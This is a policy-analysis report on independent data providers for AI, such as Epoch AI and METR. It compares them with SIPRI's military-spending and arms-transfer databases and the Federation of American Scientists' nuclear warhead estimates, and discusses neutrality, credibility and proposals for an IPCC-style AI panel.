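# Neutral Data Providers Before AI: SIPRI, the Federation of American Scientists, Climate Modelling and Our World in Data as Precedents for AI Measurement

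## Who supplies the numbers on AI, and what they are compared with

Some organizations exist mainly to supply figures that policymakers and journalists use, though they may also publish opinions. Such data providers have long covered arms, nuclear weapons, the climate and global development. Artificial intelligence acquired its own within a few years, and governments soon relied on them. Henshall (2024), in *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, reported that a Dutch government paper on generative AI and a safety report for the UK government both cited Epoch AI, a nonprofit that began as a group of volunteers. The EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI (since revoked) both set stricter rules for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Applying such rules requires someone to estimate which models exceed the threshold.

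In AI, "compute" means computing power, but the word covers two quantities. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). A data centre's compute is the rate at which its chips can perform operations. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre figures uses the word in this second sense. Multiplying the rate at which chips actually work during training by the training time gives the training compute. For example, if 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the training compute is 10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶, or about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An outsider who wants that total has to find out or guess how many chips ran, how fast and for how long.

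The other common kind of figure is an AI model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks. FrontierMath, for example, is a set of difficult mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned from Epoch AI.

Trend organizations compile figures about AI from outside the companies that develop it. Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* lists databases of chips, training compute, investment and data centres. In a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Josh You put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. Stanford University's AI Index, another trend organization, publishes a yearly compilation that takes much of its material from others. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), which compares countries, names LinkedIn as its source on skills, the data firm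 Quid as its source on private investment, and Epoch AI as one of its sources on who produces models. Readers may therefore see one provider's number under another's name, and two reports that agree may be using the same estimate.

Testing organizations run the models themselves. METR, a research nonprofit in California, gives AI agents tasks and relates their success to the time skilled people need for the same work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading companies' models, sometimes before release, which requires the developer's agreement. The company Artificial Analysis benchmarks models and publishes rankings. Epoch AI tracks trends but also runs tests. In November 2026 it reported a trial of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee.

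Four older cases offer a comparison. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), founded in 1966, publishes figures on military spending and arms transfers from open sources, meaning published material that anyone could obtain. The Federation of American Scientists estimates how many nuclear warheads each state has. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, the federation's researcher Hans Kristensen works from budget documents, treaty data, freedom-of-information requests and satellite images. In climate science, modelling groups run the same experiments under the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) runs no models and assesses the published research for governments. Our World in Data, a website based in Oxford, selects and republishes other organisations' statistics on health, poverty, energy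 and many other topics.

### Three meanings of "neutral"

Almost all of these organizations call themselves neutral, independent or impartial, but these words can mean different things. A provider can be independent of the parties it measures, so that they can't use money, staff or access to influence its figures. It can also take no position on policy, or have no preference about whether the quantity it tracks rises or falls.

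SIPRI describes itself as an independent institute that provides "data, analysis and recommendations", and after the September 2026 summit between China and the United States it published an essay recommending next steps for their talks on AI. Epoch AI makes no policy recommendations, and its director, Jaime Sevilla, writes in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that it is "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI will benefit society. But its independence is more open to question. OpenAI commissioned Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark and was the only AI company with access to it, and Sevilla concedes that this has reduced confidence in the results for OpenAI's models.

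A data provider can also be only partly silent on policy. Epoch AI reserves the right to point out a policy's consequences, and gives the example of a law that regulates developers above a compute threshold. Epoch AI might estimate how many developers the law would cover, and add that keeping the number small will require a higher threshold. This is advice only to people who want the number small. Most readers would probably still consider Epoch AI silent on the policy, though a legislator arguing over the threshold might not.

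The three kinds of neutrality also differ in how far an outsider can check them. Anyone can read a provider's publications and see whether they contain recommendations. An outsider can check independence by reading the provider's accounts and contracts, if it discloses them. Indifference depends mostly on what the staff hope for, so a reader has little evidence of it beyond the provider's own statements and its record.

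### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Neutrality does not by itself get a figure used. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, looked at how scientific information reached decision makers in American water management, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. They concluded that it needs three attributes:

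- Credibility is whether an actor perceives the information as meeting standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy.
- Salience is its relevance to the choices that the actor faces, which includes timing. Farmers need to know when the rain will come as well as how much will fall.
- Legitimacy is whether the actor perceives the process behind the information as unbiased and procedurally fair, with due regard for the concerns of the people it affects.

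An effort can fail if it has too little salience, credibility or legitimacy. The Global Biodiversity Assessment had scientific authority, but the parties to the biodiversity convention largely ignored it because they had little interest in the questions it addressed. The early IPCC had trouble with legitimacy, as participants from developing countries began to ask why so few of their own scientists took part. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), a journal article by Cash and several co-authors, repeats the main claim that efforts to put science to use are more likely to work when they raise all three attributes at once. A later paper on climate projections, *From regional climate models to usable information*, sets a slightly different standard, requiring only that information be salient, credible and legitimate enough.

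Improving one attribute can damage another. Letting officials help choose the questions makes a provider's answers more relevant to them, but outsiders may suspect that politics has shaped the science. A provider that keeps officials out protects its credibility but risks answering questions nobody in government has. Staying silent on policy makes a provider easier to accept for parties who disagree with each other, but leaves each of them to work out what the numbers imply for policy.

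All three attributes are judgments by an audience, so one government can accept a figure that another rejects. Cash and colleagues observe that people who cannot evaluate the science themselves judge it by who took part and whether the organization has been right before. The scheme is limited as a yardstick because it measures whether people will use a figure, and a wrong figure could score well on all three counts for years. Testing accuracy requires an outside check, in which a later disclosure or observation is compared with the original estimate. How often and how soon such checks become available varies widely between fields.

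### Who has compared AI measurement with older fields

Most people who have published a comparison chose the IPCC, and most of them were proposing a new institution. In July 2023, Mulgan, Malone and colleagues used the comparison in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023* to argue for a body that would pool data on AI spending and uses, keep a database of incidents and a register of important systems, and publish an annual report that could build on Stanford's AI Index. They thought it would have to work far faster than the IPCC. They wanted it to focus on "facts and analysis more than prescription", but it would still advise on policy by offering governments regulatory options and model laws.

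That October Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, drew a stricter lesson from the same precedent. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman and Schmidt, 2023), they stressed that the IPCC does no fundamental research of its own. They argued that an AI panel could avoid the conflicts of interest that come with a more active role by staying out of primary research and policy proposals. A formal version followed eight days later, with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, among the signatories. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) said that the panel should rely on commonly agreed metrics and, where none existed, "help produce them". This was a considerable change from the role of the IPCC, which could assess a large body of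 measurements that other people had already made. The proposal's wording suggests that AI had no equivalent.

It also matters that two of the signatories, Amodei and Suleyman, ran companies that the panel would have assessed. Suleyman headed the startup Inflection AI at the time. The proposal calls for stable funding to keep the panel independent. Under the heading "Impartial", it says the panel should protect companies' intellectual property so that they feel comfortable sharing detailed information. A panel could meet that condition and still depend on the companies for all its information.

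*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considered a Commission on Frontier AI modelled on the IPCC, but doubted that the model would transfer. The commission would follow the IPCC's formula of being "policy-relevant" without being "policy-prescriptive". However, the paper noted that the most recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors from 66 states and drew on 14,000 papers, while research on the risks of advanced AI was thin. If governments nominated the experts, as they do for the IPCC, there would be no robust discipline to buffer the commission against political interests. The group, which included researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, concluded that a commission with broad political representation might not build a consensus at all, and that smaller, less formal advisory panels might better suit the pace of the technology.

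*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes how slowly the IPCC gains political acceptance. Representatives of 195 states approve its summary for policymakers line by line, and the whole process typically takes five to seven years. The paper accepts that a process of this kind is necessary, because scientific rigour alone does not win legitimacy. But it judges AI's impacts harder to measure and predict than the climate's, and companies keep much of the relevant data to themselves. It therefore proposes that the United Nations run a slow, broad process with its member states, while a separate body of independent scientists reports every year on advanced AI. In the terms of Cash and colleagues, the first would supply most of the legitimacy and the second most of the credibility, as well as timeliness. The plan's weak point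 is whether legitimacy can pass from one report to the other, and the paper warns that close ties could slow the independent report.

Later papers discuss the IPCC as a precedent for other purposes. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) uses it to argue that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, should organize the field's consensus, and groups the lessons under legitimacy, credibility and impact. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop on risk modelling whose participants liked the idea of one body that synthesizes many independent models, though they noted the IPCC's limits as a means of governance. The participants preferred NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a precedent for handling information that companies hesitate to give a regulator, and asked for a trusted third party outside both government and industry.

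Wallsten (2026) disagrees about what is missing, arguing in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* that AI governance has no vocabulary comparable to the one the RAND Corporation developed for nuclear policy. Over about fifteen years, the research institute's scholars and associates worked out ideas such as deterrence and second-strike capability, which made it possible to discuss nuclear policy. He proposes an institution of about fourteen resident scholars, on roughly $12 million a year, that would not need access to companies' models or training data. If he is right, better figures will help less than their producers hope, because governments lack the concepts to use them. It seems more likely that governments are short of both figures and concepts. Wallsten himself cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that policymakers have limited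 visibility into how companies identify and manage risks in practice, and new concepts would not fix that.

Sevilla told Henshall in 2024 that Epoch AI wanted to do for AI what William Nordhaus had done for climate change. Nordhaus, an economist, joined models of the climate to models of the economy and used them to recommend a price on carbon, so the comparison fits Epoch AI's forecasting better than its rule against making recommendations. Henshall himself drew a comparison with climate models, which he contrasted with a public debate about AI that relied on the guesses of pundits and chief executives. A year later Sevilla named Our World in Data, the AI Index and Artificial Analysis as organizations doing similar work, but said that none was quite the right analogue and that Epoch AI had a niche to itself.

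Nobody appears to have compared the AI trackers with SIPRI in print, so that comparison is this report's own, as is any between METR and the four older cases. The Federation of American Scientists and the AI trackers do at least share some methods. The Federation's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as an independent layer of evidence that can support permits, news articles and company announcements, and cites Epoch AI's data-centre hub as a project that already combines such sources. Kristensen's warhead counts use a similar mix of documents and images.

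## SIPRI: military spending and arms transfers from open sources

Alva Myrdal, who represented Sweden at the nuclear disarmament talks in Geneva in the 1960s, wanted negotiators to have impartial data on nuclear weapons. Perlo-Freeman and Sköns (2016), who had both led SIPRI's work on military spending, trace the institute back to this idea in *Snakes and ladders*. By the time SIPRI opened in July 1966, its task had grown to include chemical and biological weapons, the arms trade and military budgets.

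In December 1964 the foreign minister, Torsten Nilsson, put Myrdal in charge of a committee of six to study the proposal. In March 1966 he asked parliament to fund the institute. In the founding bill, the Swedish Government's *Kungl. Maj:ts proposition nr 76 år 1966* (1966), he wrote that Swedish authorities should have no influence on the content of the research. He also wanted staff and leaders from countries with different political and economic systems. According to Archives Hub's *Zuckerman Archive*, Myrdal and Britain's disarmament minister, Lord Chalfont, urged the British scientist Solly Zuckerman to join the institute's Scientific Council.

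Nilsson kept disarmament as the institute's first priority, although some of the bodies that commented on the committee's report disliked that emphasis. The office that oversaw Sweden's universities thought studying the underlying conflicts would do more for peace in the long run than designing advanced systems of arms control. The Swedish Peace and Arbitration Society thought technical research on disarmament mattered little, and wanted the institute to study why states distrust each other.

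Myrdal openly wanted SIPRI's data to support disarmament. In a passage reprinted in Science for Peace's *In memoriam* (1986), she praised the institute's staff for having "scrupulously kept its independence", then urged that "we disarmers" keep campaigning for public enlightenment. She often cited SIPRI's figures in her book *The Game of Disarmament*, as PRIO's *Alva Myrdal, Research, and Nuclear Disarmament* points out. So SIPRI's founders aimed at only one of the three kinds of neutrality, independence from the parties measured. The institute has always spoken about policy, and Myrdal plainly hoped that the quantities it tracked would fall.

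### Who appoints and who pays

Under SIPRI's *Statutes*, last amended in 2018, the Swedish government appoints the chair and the seven to nine other members of the governing board, for terms of up to five years. The board, the research staff and the staff unions nominate the candidates. The board appoints the director after consulting the researchers and the unions. Myrdal's committee had proposed that the board appoint the director, but Nilsson gave that power to the government, which still held it in 2012, according to the encyclopedia article *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute*. The government also appoints both auditors, currently a chartered accountant and an official at the foreign ministry, which passes the state's grant on to SIPRI.

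A government unhappy with SIPRI could therefore replace board members as their terms ended, or cut the budget, but these powers don't give it a say over any particular figure.

The budget has changed more than the statutes. Myrdal's committee expected the first year to cost 905,000 kronor, of which 495,000 was for salaries, 270,000 for running costs and 140,000 for equipment and premises. Nilsson asked parliament for 900,000, so the state was to pay for almost everything. The committee was willing to let SIPRI take limited funding from other states and private donors, mainly for individual projects.

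SIPRI now gets most of its income from external projects. The accounts in its *Annual Review 2025* (2026) show that projects brought in 70 per cent of its operating income of SEK 112.6 million, while a core grant from parliament of SEK 28.4 million provided about 25 per cent. The accounts do not tie the grant to particular expenses, but it would cover less than two-fifths of the SEK 75.4 million in staff costs even if SIPRI spent it on nothing else.

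Besides the core grant, Swedish government agencies paid for SEK 19 million of projects in 2024, which brought the Swedish share of SIPRI's income to about 45 per cent, according to its *Annual Report for 2024*. Other governments supplied another 21 per cent. This money is less secure than the core grant. The foreign ministry cut what it calls strategic funding from SEK 32.5 million in 2022 to 15 million in 2024. SIPRI lost money in 2023 and 2024, and its reserves fell by half in 2024, to SEK 6.1 million. The Swedish Ministry for Foreign Affairs then announced in *Government to increase support to peace and security research* (2025) an extra SEK 14 million for 2025, and SIPRI returned to an operating surplus.

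Some of the donors are governments whose forces SIPRI measures. SIPRI's 2020 donor list includes the Chinese embassy, which gave SEK 1.4 million, and the French embassy. The 2023 list includes Taiwan's defence ministry and the American aid agency USAID. The Chinese sum was about 1.5 per cent of SIPRI's income in 2020, which seems too little to buy much influence, and rival governments appear on the same lists. The lists give amounts, so readers who suspect a donor of influence can check how much it gave.

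### Building the spending database

SIPRI's database of military expenditure covers the years from 1949 to 2025. It measures what goes into armed forces and not what comes out, so a rising figure does not show that an army has become stronger. SIPRI's *Sources and methods* for the database ranks the evidence in three classes:

1. Official figures from the government concerned, such as budget documents, defence white papers and replies to questionnaires from SIPRI or the United Nations.
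2. Publications that quote official figures, such as the statistics of NATO and the International Monetary Fund (IMF).
3. Specialist journals and newspapers.

Outside experts help gather the material, usually on their own countries, and are typically paid $150 to $500 a year. In its early decades SIPRI generally avoided two rival data collections, from the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London and the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, because they did not always use open sources. Readers could not have reproduced an estimate based on secret intelligence, though it might have been more accurate.

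The researchers then compare the official figures with a guideline definition, which SIPRI adapted from NATO's. It covers spending on the armed forces, defence ministries, military space activities, and paramilitary forces trained and equipped for military operations. This includes pay, military pensions, operations, procurement, research, bases and military aid, but excludes civil defence, veterans' benefits and the cost of demobilizing soldiers.

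SIPRI counts military aid as spending by the donor, which can change the headline figures. American spending fell to $954 billion in 2025. Arab News' *Global military spending rises 2.9 percent despite US decline over Ukraine freeze* reported that SIPRI attributed the fall mainly to Washington approving no new financial military assistance for Ukraine, after $127 billion in the previous three years. The fall therefore did not mainly reflect a cut in America's own forces.

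Many governments publish too little detail for SIPRI to apply the definition. In those cases, SIPRI uses the national figures as they are and tries to keep each country's definition the same from year to year, even if it differs from a neighbour's. If a country leaves pensions out of its budget every year, its spending will look too low next to that of a country that includes them, but its trend will still be about right. SIPRI therefore recommends the data for comparisons over time and warns that they may not suit close comparison between countries. Journalists rank countries by spending anyway, and Perlo-Freeman and Sköns write that the institute realized people made such comparisons despite its advice.

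When no single source covers the whole period, SIPRI joins two. It uses the better source unchanged and takes only the yearly percentage changes from the other. Suppose a finance ministry's series starts in 1990 at 100 million, and an older series, which omits pensions, gives 80 million for 1989 and 88 million for 1990. The older series grew by 10 per cent, so the estimate for 1989 is 100 divided by 1.1, or about 91 million. This works well as long as pensions grew at roughly the same rate as the rest of military spending.

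SIPRI prints its own estimates in blue. It uses red for figures that are uncertain for other reasons, such as a doubtful source or very high inflation. The newest figures usually have neither marking, although they come from budgets and often change once governments report what they actually spent.

If a state publishes nothing, SIPRI gives no figure. Its estimates must rest on empirical evidence and are "never based on assumptions or extrapolations". SIPRI relaxes this rule slightly for regional and world totals, where it fills short gaps by assuming that a country followed its region's trend. If the gap has lasted for many years, it leaves the country out. The world total for 2025, $2.89 trillion, therefore excludes North Korea, which has had no usable data since 2018, and the United Arab Emirates, which has had none since 2014. The Emirates buy advanced weapons, so the true total must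 be higher. SIPRI lists the missing countries, but newspapers seldom print the list.

### The estimate for China

SIPRI generally accepts a government's figures until it has convincing information to the contrary. China is the most important exception. It publishes a defence budget, but other ministries and local governments also pay for military activities. The political scientist Shaoguang Wang developed a method for estimating the total, which SIPRI published in its 1999 Yearbook. Nan Tian and Fei Su revised the method in 2021.

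The method adds eight items to the official budget. Four of them now stand at zero: extra military construction, the army's commercial earnings, subsidies to the arms industry, and arms imports from outside the defence budget. The other four still add to the total, and the evidence for them varies a great deal:

- The People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. Chinese yearbooks gave its actual spending up to 2019. SIPRI derived the figure for 2020 from the change in the public security budget.
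- Payments to soldiers who retire or leave the forces, also from published accounts up to 2019. This item fits SIPRI's own definition only in part, since the definition includes pensions but excludes demobilization.
- The Coast Guard, which publishes no budget. SIPRI assumed that half of its spending in 2015, or 5.6 billion yuan, was military. It then raised the figure in line with the number of ships, to 11.8 billion yuan in 2020.
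- Military research and development outside the defence budget.

The estimate for research is the weakest of these, and SIPRI says that research spending can at present "only be the subject of educated guesswork". SIPRI starts with the central government's spending on science and technology and subtracts the share of the civilian agencies that publish annual reports. It assumes that the rest goes to agencies with military and security work, and counts 90 per cent of it as military. If the central government spent 100 billion yuan and those civilian agencies received 60 billion, SIPRI would count 36 billion as military research. With a military share of 70 per cent, it would count 28 billion.

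For most recent years, SIPRI's estimate of China's military spending is around 1.4 times the official budget. By SIPRI's count, the United States, China and Russia together spent $1.48 trillion in 2025. The United States spent $954 billion of this and Russia spent $190 billion (the Russian figure is as reported by TASS, the Russian state news agency), which leaves about $336 billion for China. If the usual ratio held in 2025, SIPRI added about $96 billion to China's official budget, more than Ukraine's entire military spending that year.

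The 90 per cent share and the Coast Guard's 50 per cent are hard to reconcile with the rule against assumptions. But SIPRI could not publish a world total without figures for China and Russia, and Perlo-Freeman and Sköns say that Wang's series, and a similar one for the Soviet Union and Russia by the economist Julian Cooper, were necessary for that purpose. An estimate with stated assumptions is probably more useful than printing China's official budget with a warning or leaving China blank, though readers can't tell from the $2.89 trillion total that it includes guesswork.

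An analyst can reach a much higher figure for China's military spending by counting more items. In 2006 the US–China Policy Foundation broadly agreed with SIPRI's list, but added more local government funding, some of the cost of officers' higher education, and compensation for disaster relief. It did not produce its own total because it concluded there was too little information for a reasonable estimate.

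Prices make a bigger difference. SIPRI converts yuan to dollars at market exchange rates, but a dollar's worth of yuan buys more in China than a dollar buys in America. If prices in China were half the American level, correcting for this would double the estimate, even though the forces and the spending counted were the same. The correction uses purchasing power parities, which are exchange rates adjusted for differences in prices. SIPRI compared the two methods in its 1999 Yearbook and found that the choice had a huge effect on the figures for developing countries.

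The case for the higher figure is that Chinese soldiers and shipyard workers cost less, so market rates understate what the money buys. But the available parities reflect prices across the whole economy, and advanced missiles may not be cheap in China even if haircuts are. Perlo-Freeman and Sköns warn of large margins of error. SIPRI kept market rates for its main tables, and from 2003 the Yearbook gave both versions for the largest spenders. This seems a fair compromise, since the two versions measure different things. Nobody outside has checked either figure, because China has not published its full military spending, and SIPRI accepts that no completely accurate figure is possible until it does.

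### Measuring arms transfers

SIPRI measures arms transfers in a unit it invented, the trend-indicator value (TIV), which measures the military resources transferred, regardless of what the buyer paid. Prices cannot show how many weapons are moving around the world, because governments often keep the price of an arms deal secret or give the weapons away.

SIPRI begins with a core set of weapons whose production cost it knows. It values any other weapon by comparing it with these, looking at weight, speed, range, payload, electronics, engine, armament and year of production. A used weapon counts for 40 per cent of a new one, or 66 per cent if the supplier has significantly refurbished or modified it. SIPRI then multiplies the value by the number delivered that year. SIPRI's *Sources and methods* for the database gives four examples from 2025:

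| Delivery | Number | Value of each (million TIV) | Total (million TIV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New F-15 fighters, United States to Qatar | 6 | 75 | 450 |
| Used Rafale fighters, France to Croatia | 4 | 22 (40 per cent of 55) | 88 |
| Trent-700 engines, United Kingdom to the United Arab Emirates | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| K-9 howitzers, built in Australia under a South Korean licence | 2 | 4.5 | 9 |

The 450 million for Qatar does not measure what Qatar paid, though people often read TIV figures as money because they run to hundreds of millions and start from production costs. The total would have been the same if the United States had donated the aircraft or charged double. SIPRI warns against comparing TIV figures with GDP, military spending or the value of export licences. They can show that Qatar's delivery had about five times the TIV of Croatia's, or that one supplier's share of world transfers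 has grown.

SIPRI once used the TIV in its own estimate for China, but only to estimate changes over time. It priced China's arms imports using values that Russia had published. For years without a Russian figure, it adjusted the last known value by the percentage change in the TIV.

The researchers find the deliveries in trade journals such as *Jane's Defence Weekly*, newspapers, company reports, parliamentary records, national export reports and the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms. These sources often disagree on dates and numbers, and sometimes on the type of weapon. SIPRI puts uncertain entries in brackets and records a supplier or recipient as "unknown" when it cannot identify one. It corrects old entries, as far back as 1950, when it learns more, and it applies any change in how it calculates the TIV to earlier years too. A published figure for 1985 may therefore change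 decades later.

Open sources also limit what SIPRI can count. The database leaves out small arms, ordinary ammunition, trucks and artillery below 100 millimetres because too little information is available on them. This has been a serious gap in the war in Ukraine. According to SIPRI's separate figures on the arms industry, the Czechoslovak Group nearly tripled its arms revenue in 2024, partly by supplying artillery shells to Ukraine, but ordinary shells have no TIV. Ukraine became the world's largest importer of major arms by SIPRI's measure even without them.

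### Lost records

SIPRI's main promise about its spending data is consistency over time, and several times it nearly lost the ability to keep that promise. Elisabeth Sköns arrived as a student in late 1978 to compile the spending tables. She found the printed Yearbooks, a small box of cards with the sources for some countries, a set of instructions, a pile of empty worksheets and a calculator. By 1979 she had rebuilt the series back to 1950.

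In 1987 SIPRI stopped publishing regional and world totals because it had no reliable data for the Soviet Union or China, and its researchers worried that adding up figures with different definitions gave totals that meant little. When the project later changed staff, it produced no data in 1993 and 1994, and the Yearbooks for those years had no spending tables. The records of sources and calculations for 1985 to 1997 also disappeared, so although the printed figures survived, nobody could say how SIPRI had arrived at them.

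Sköns came back in 1997 and started again with 158 countries. She set up the ranking of sources and the network of experts, and commissioned the Chinese and Russian estimates. SIPRI also put the data on a computer for the first time, in a database that Perlo-Freeman and Sköns call rough and rudimentary. The new series went back only to 1988, so anyone who wanted to study the Cold War had to use old Yearbooks, whose figures were not consistent with the new ones.

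SIPRI did not close that gap until 2015. Sam Perlo-Freeman, who took over the project in 2009, applied for funding twice without success. Work began in 2010 because a doctoral student, Jennifer Brauner, needed older figures for the Middle East and came to SIPRI as an intern to collect them. Over the next five years, other students and researchers went through the archives for the remaining regions. A group of economists then tested the data in their own research, which led to corrections before SIPRI released a trial version in April 2016.

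The rebuilt figures for years before 1988 are less reliable than the recent ones. Only 28 per cent of the data points come from the countries' own documents. IMF and United Nations publications each supply 21 per cent, and NATO supplies 17 per cent. The IMF's definition of defence leaves out military pensions, so many of the early series depend on the method of joining two sources. The rebuilt figures were still a great improvement, because researchers had badly wanted a long series. Today they also reach people who have never opened a Yearbook, through sites such as Our World in Data.

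This happened because one or two people kept the records and then left, even though the institute was already well known. The two researchers who did the rebuilding deserve credit for making most of the story public, since outsiders could have seen the missing tables but not the missing files.

### Drift, and the end of Swedish neutrality

On SIPRI's fiftieth anniversary in 2016, the peace researcher Jan Oberg, who had been an intern there in the 1970s, renewed the Peace and Arbitration Society's objection of 1966. He wrote that the institute studied wars and weapons and had almost nothing to offer on how to make peace. He watched interviews with four board members and found only the views of governments, from people with no background in academic peace research. He called SIPRI "mainly government-financed and not exactly independent", and suggested renaming it the Stockholm International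 Military Security Institute. A harsher article, Radio Free's *SIPRI's ongoing decay from peace to mainstream military security* (2025), attacked the choice of Karim Haggag, a career diplomat, as the new director.

Oberg is right about SIPRI's funding, if one counts money from every government and not only Sweden's. His charge of drift is weaker, because Myrdal's committee recommended that the institute concentrate first on disarmament and arms regulation, and SIPRI now also studies peace operations, local dialogue in Iraq and conflict prevention in West Africa. In any case, his complaint is about what SIPRI chooses to study. He has "the greatest respect" for its meticulous collection of data from open sources, and thinks it is still very good at it. His acceptance of the figures is better evidence of their credibility than praise from a donor, because he is such a severe critic.

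Sweden's entry into NATO in March 2024 raised a new question about SIPRI's independence. Nilsson had given Sweden's neutrality as a reason for putting the institute there, but Sweden, its host and largest funder, now belongs to an alliance whose spending SIPRI measures. SIPRI also works with NATO. In 2024 its staff briefed a NATO command headquarters in Virginia and gave a keynote speech at a NATO conference in Helsinki.

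So far there is little sign of damage. In 2026 TASS reported SIPRI's new spending figures, including the $190 billion for Russia, without disputing them. A United Nations report on military spending drew extensively on SIPRI's data in September 2025. News articles mentioning the institute rose from 69,300 in 2024 to more than 79,000 in 2025. In 2024 SIPRI brought more than 35 experts from China, Russia, the United States and the European Union to a workshop on reducing cyber risks. This evidence is indirect, and a news agency may print a figure that its government would reject in a negotiation.

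The figures may also be better protected than the institute's other work. A Russian official who distrusts Sweden can still check SIPRI's number for Russia against Russia's own budget. The official has no similar way to check whether a SIPRI workshop is even-handed, and would look instead at who runs the institute. One of the board members Oberg watched in 2016 was a Russian scholar. The board listed for 2025 has members from Sweden, Ghana, Singapore, Egypt, France, India, Britain and the United States, and none from Russia or China.

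## The Federation of American Scientists: estimating secret nuclear arsenals

Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have never published the size of their nuclear arsenals, so the public has to rely on outsiders' estimates. The best known appear in the Nuclear Notebook, a column in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that four researchers at the Federation of American Scientists now write.

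*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a regularly updated web page, estimates that there were 12,187 nuclear warheads in the world at the start of 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, held by armed forces for use. The rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. The world total is falling because the United States and Russia are still dismantling old warheads, but military stockpiles have begun to grow again.

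The Notebook grew out of a project at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. In the early 1980s its researchers wanted to give the public basic facts about American nuclear weapons, such as how many there were and where the government made and kept them. Thomas Cochran and William Arkin published the first volume of their *Nuclear Weapons Databook* in 1984, after years of filing freedom-of-information requests and reading budgets and transcripts of congressional hearings. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Private sleuths pierced nuclear veil*, alarmed officials called the two men in to ask where they had got the numbers because, Cochran recalled, they "thought there was a leak in the system."

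Arkin and Robert S. Norris started the Notebook in May 1987 to keep the Databook up to date. *Counting nuclear warheads in the public interest* (Norris and Kristensen, 2015) recounts that Hans Kristensen joined in 2001, Arkin left in 2002, and the column moved to the Federation in 2010. Norris was still working on it in 2015. He and Kristensen call continuity and institutional memory essential to the work, and the loss of SIPRI's spending records suggests they are right. The current authors are Kristensen, Matt Korda, Eliana Johns and Mackenzie Knight-Boyle.

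Some of the team's best-known work relied on government records instead of estimates. Through a long freedom-of-information campaign, they obtained a censored Pentagon history of where the United States had kept nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and used it to reconstruct a table of deployments by country. Japan, which has a law against nuclear weapons on its territory, learned from the Notebook in 2000 that the United States had once kept them on Chichi Jima and Iwo Jima.

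### Building the count for Russia

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, draw on three kinds of evidence. States supply some of it themselves, in official statements, budgets, military parades, declassified documents and treaty declarations. News media, think tanks and industry publications supply more. The authors also buy or download commercial satellite images, which show missile silos, submarine bases, airfields and probable warhead stores. They check each data point against several sources. Their count for March 2026 was as follows:

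| Russian warheads | Estimate |
|---|---|
| On land-based long-range missiles | 892 |
| On submarine-launched missiles | 704 |
| At bomber bases | 200 |
| Other strategic warheads, in storage | 810 |
| Non-strategic warheads, in storage | 1,794 |
| **Military stockpile** | **4,400** |
| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | 1,020 |
| **Total inventory** | **5,420** |

Strategic weapons are the long-range ones that Russia could use against American cities and bases, and non-strategic weapons are mostly for use on or near a battlefield.

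The Federation's researchers start with the launchers, because these are large and hard to hide. Russian commanders sometimes reveal in year-end interviews how many new missiles entered service. The researchers then estimate how many warheads each launcher carries, which satellites cannot show. They assume that two of Russia's 13 submarines are out of service for maintenance at any time, and count 704 warheads for the other 11, or 64 per boat.

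Until recently, analysts could check such assumptions against treaty data. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and required them to exchange figures. Analysts could use the totals to estimate how many warheads each type of missile carried. Suppose a country declares 300 warheads on 100 missiles, and satellite images and parades indicate that half the missiles are a small type with one warhead each. The 50 large missiles must then carry the other 250 warheads, an average of five each, even if each has room for six.

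Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, gave 1,549 warheads on 540 launchers. The Notebook estimates 1,796 deployed strategic warheads. Most of the difference comes from bombers. The treaty counted one warhead for each bomber, whatever it could carry, while the Notebook counts the weapons stored at bomber bases because crews could load them quickly. But the Notebook also estimates 1,596 warheads on missiles, at least 47 more than Russia declared for its missiles in 2022. Russia may have added a few warheads since then, or the estimate may have become less accurate. The US State Department could not settle the question either, reporting that Russia "may have exceeded" the limit by a small number during parts of 2024.

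The non-strategic weapons are much harder to count. New START did not cover them, and nearly every launcher that can fire one can also fire a conventional weapon, so counting a nuclear warhead for every launcher would inflate the total. Many of the warheads are decades old, and outsiders do not know which ones Russia intends to replace. The authors say they do not have high confidence in this part of the count. The figure of 1,794 is the sum of several smaller estimates, so its last two digits do not indicate precision.

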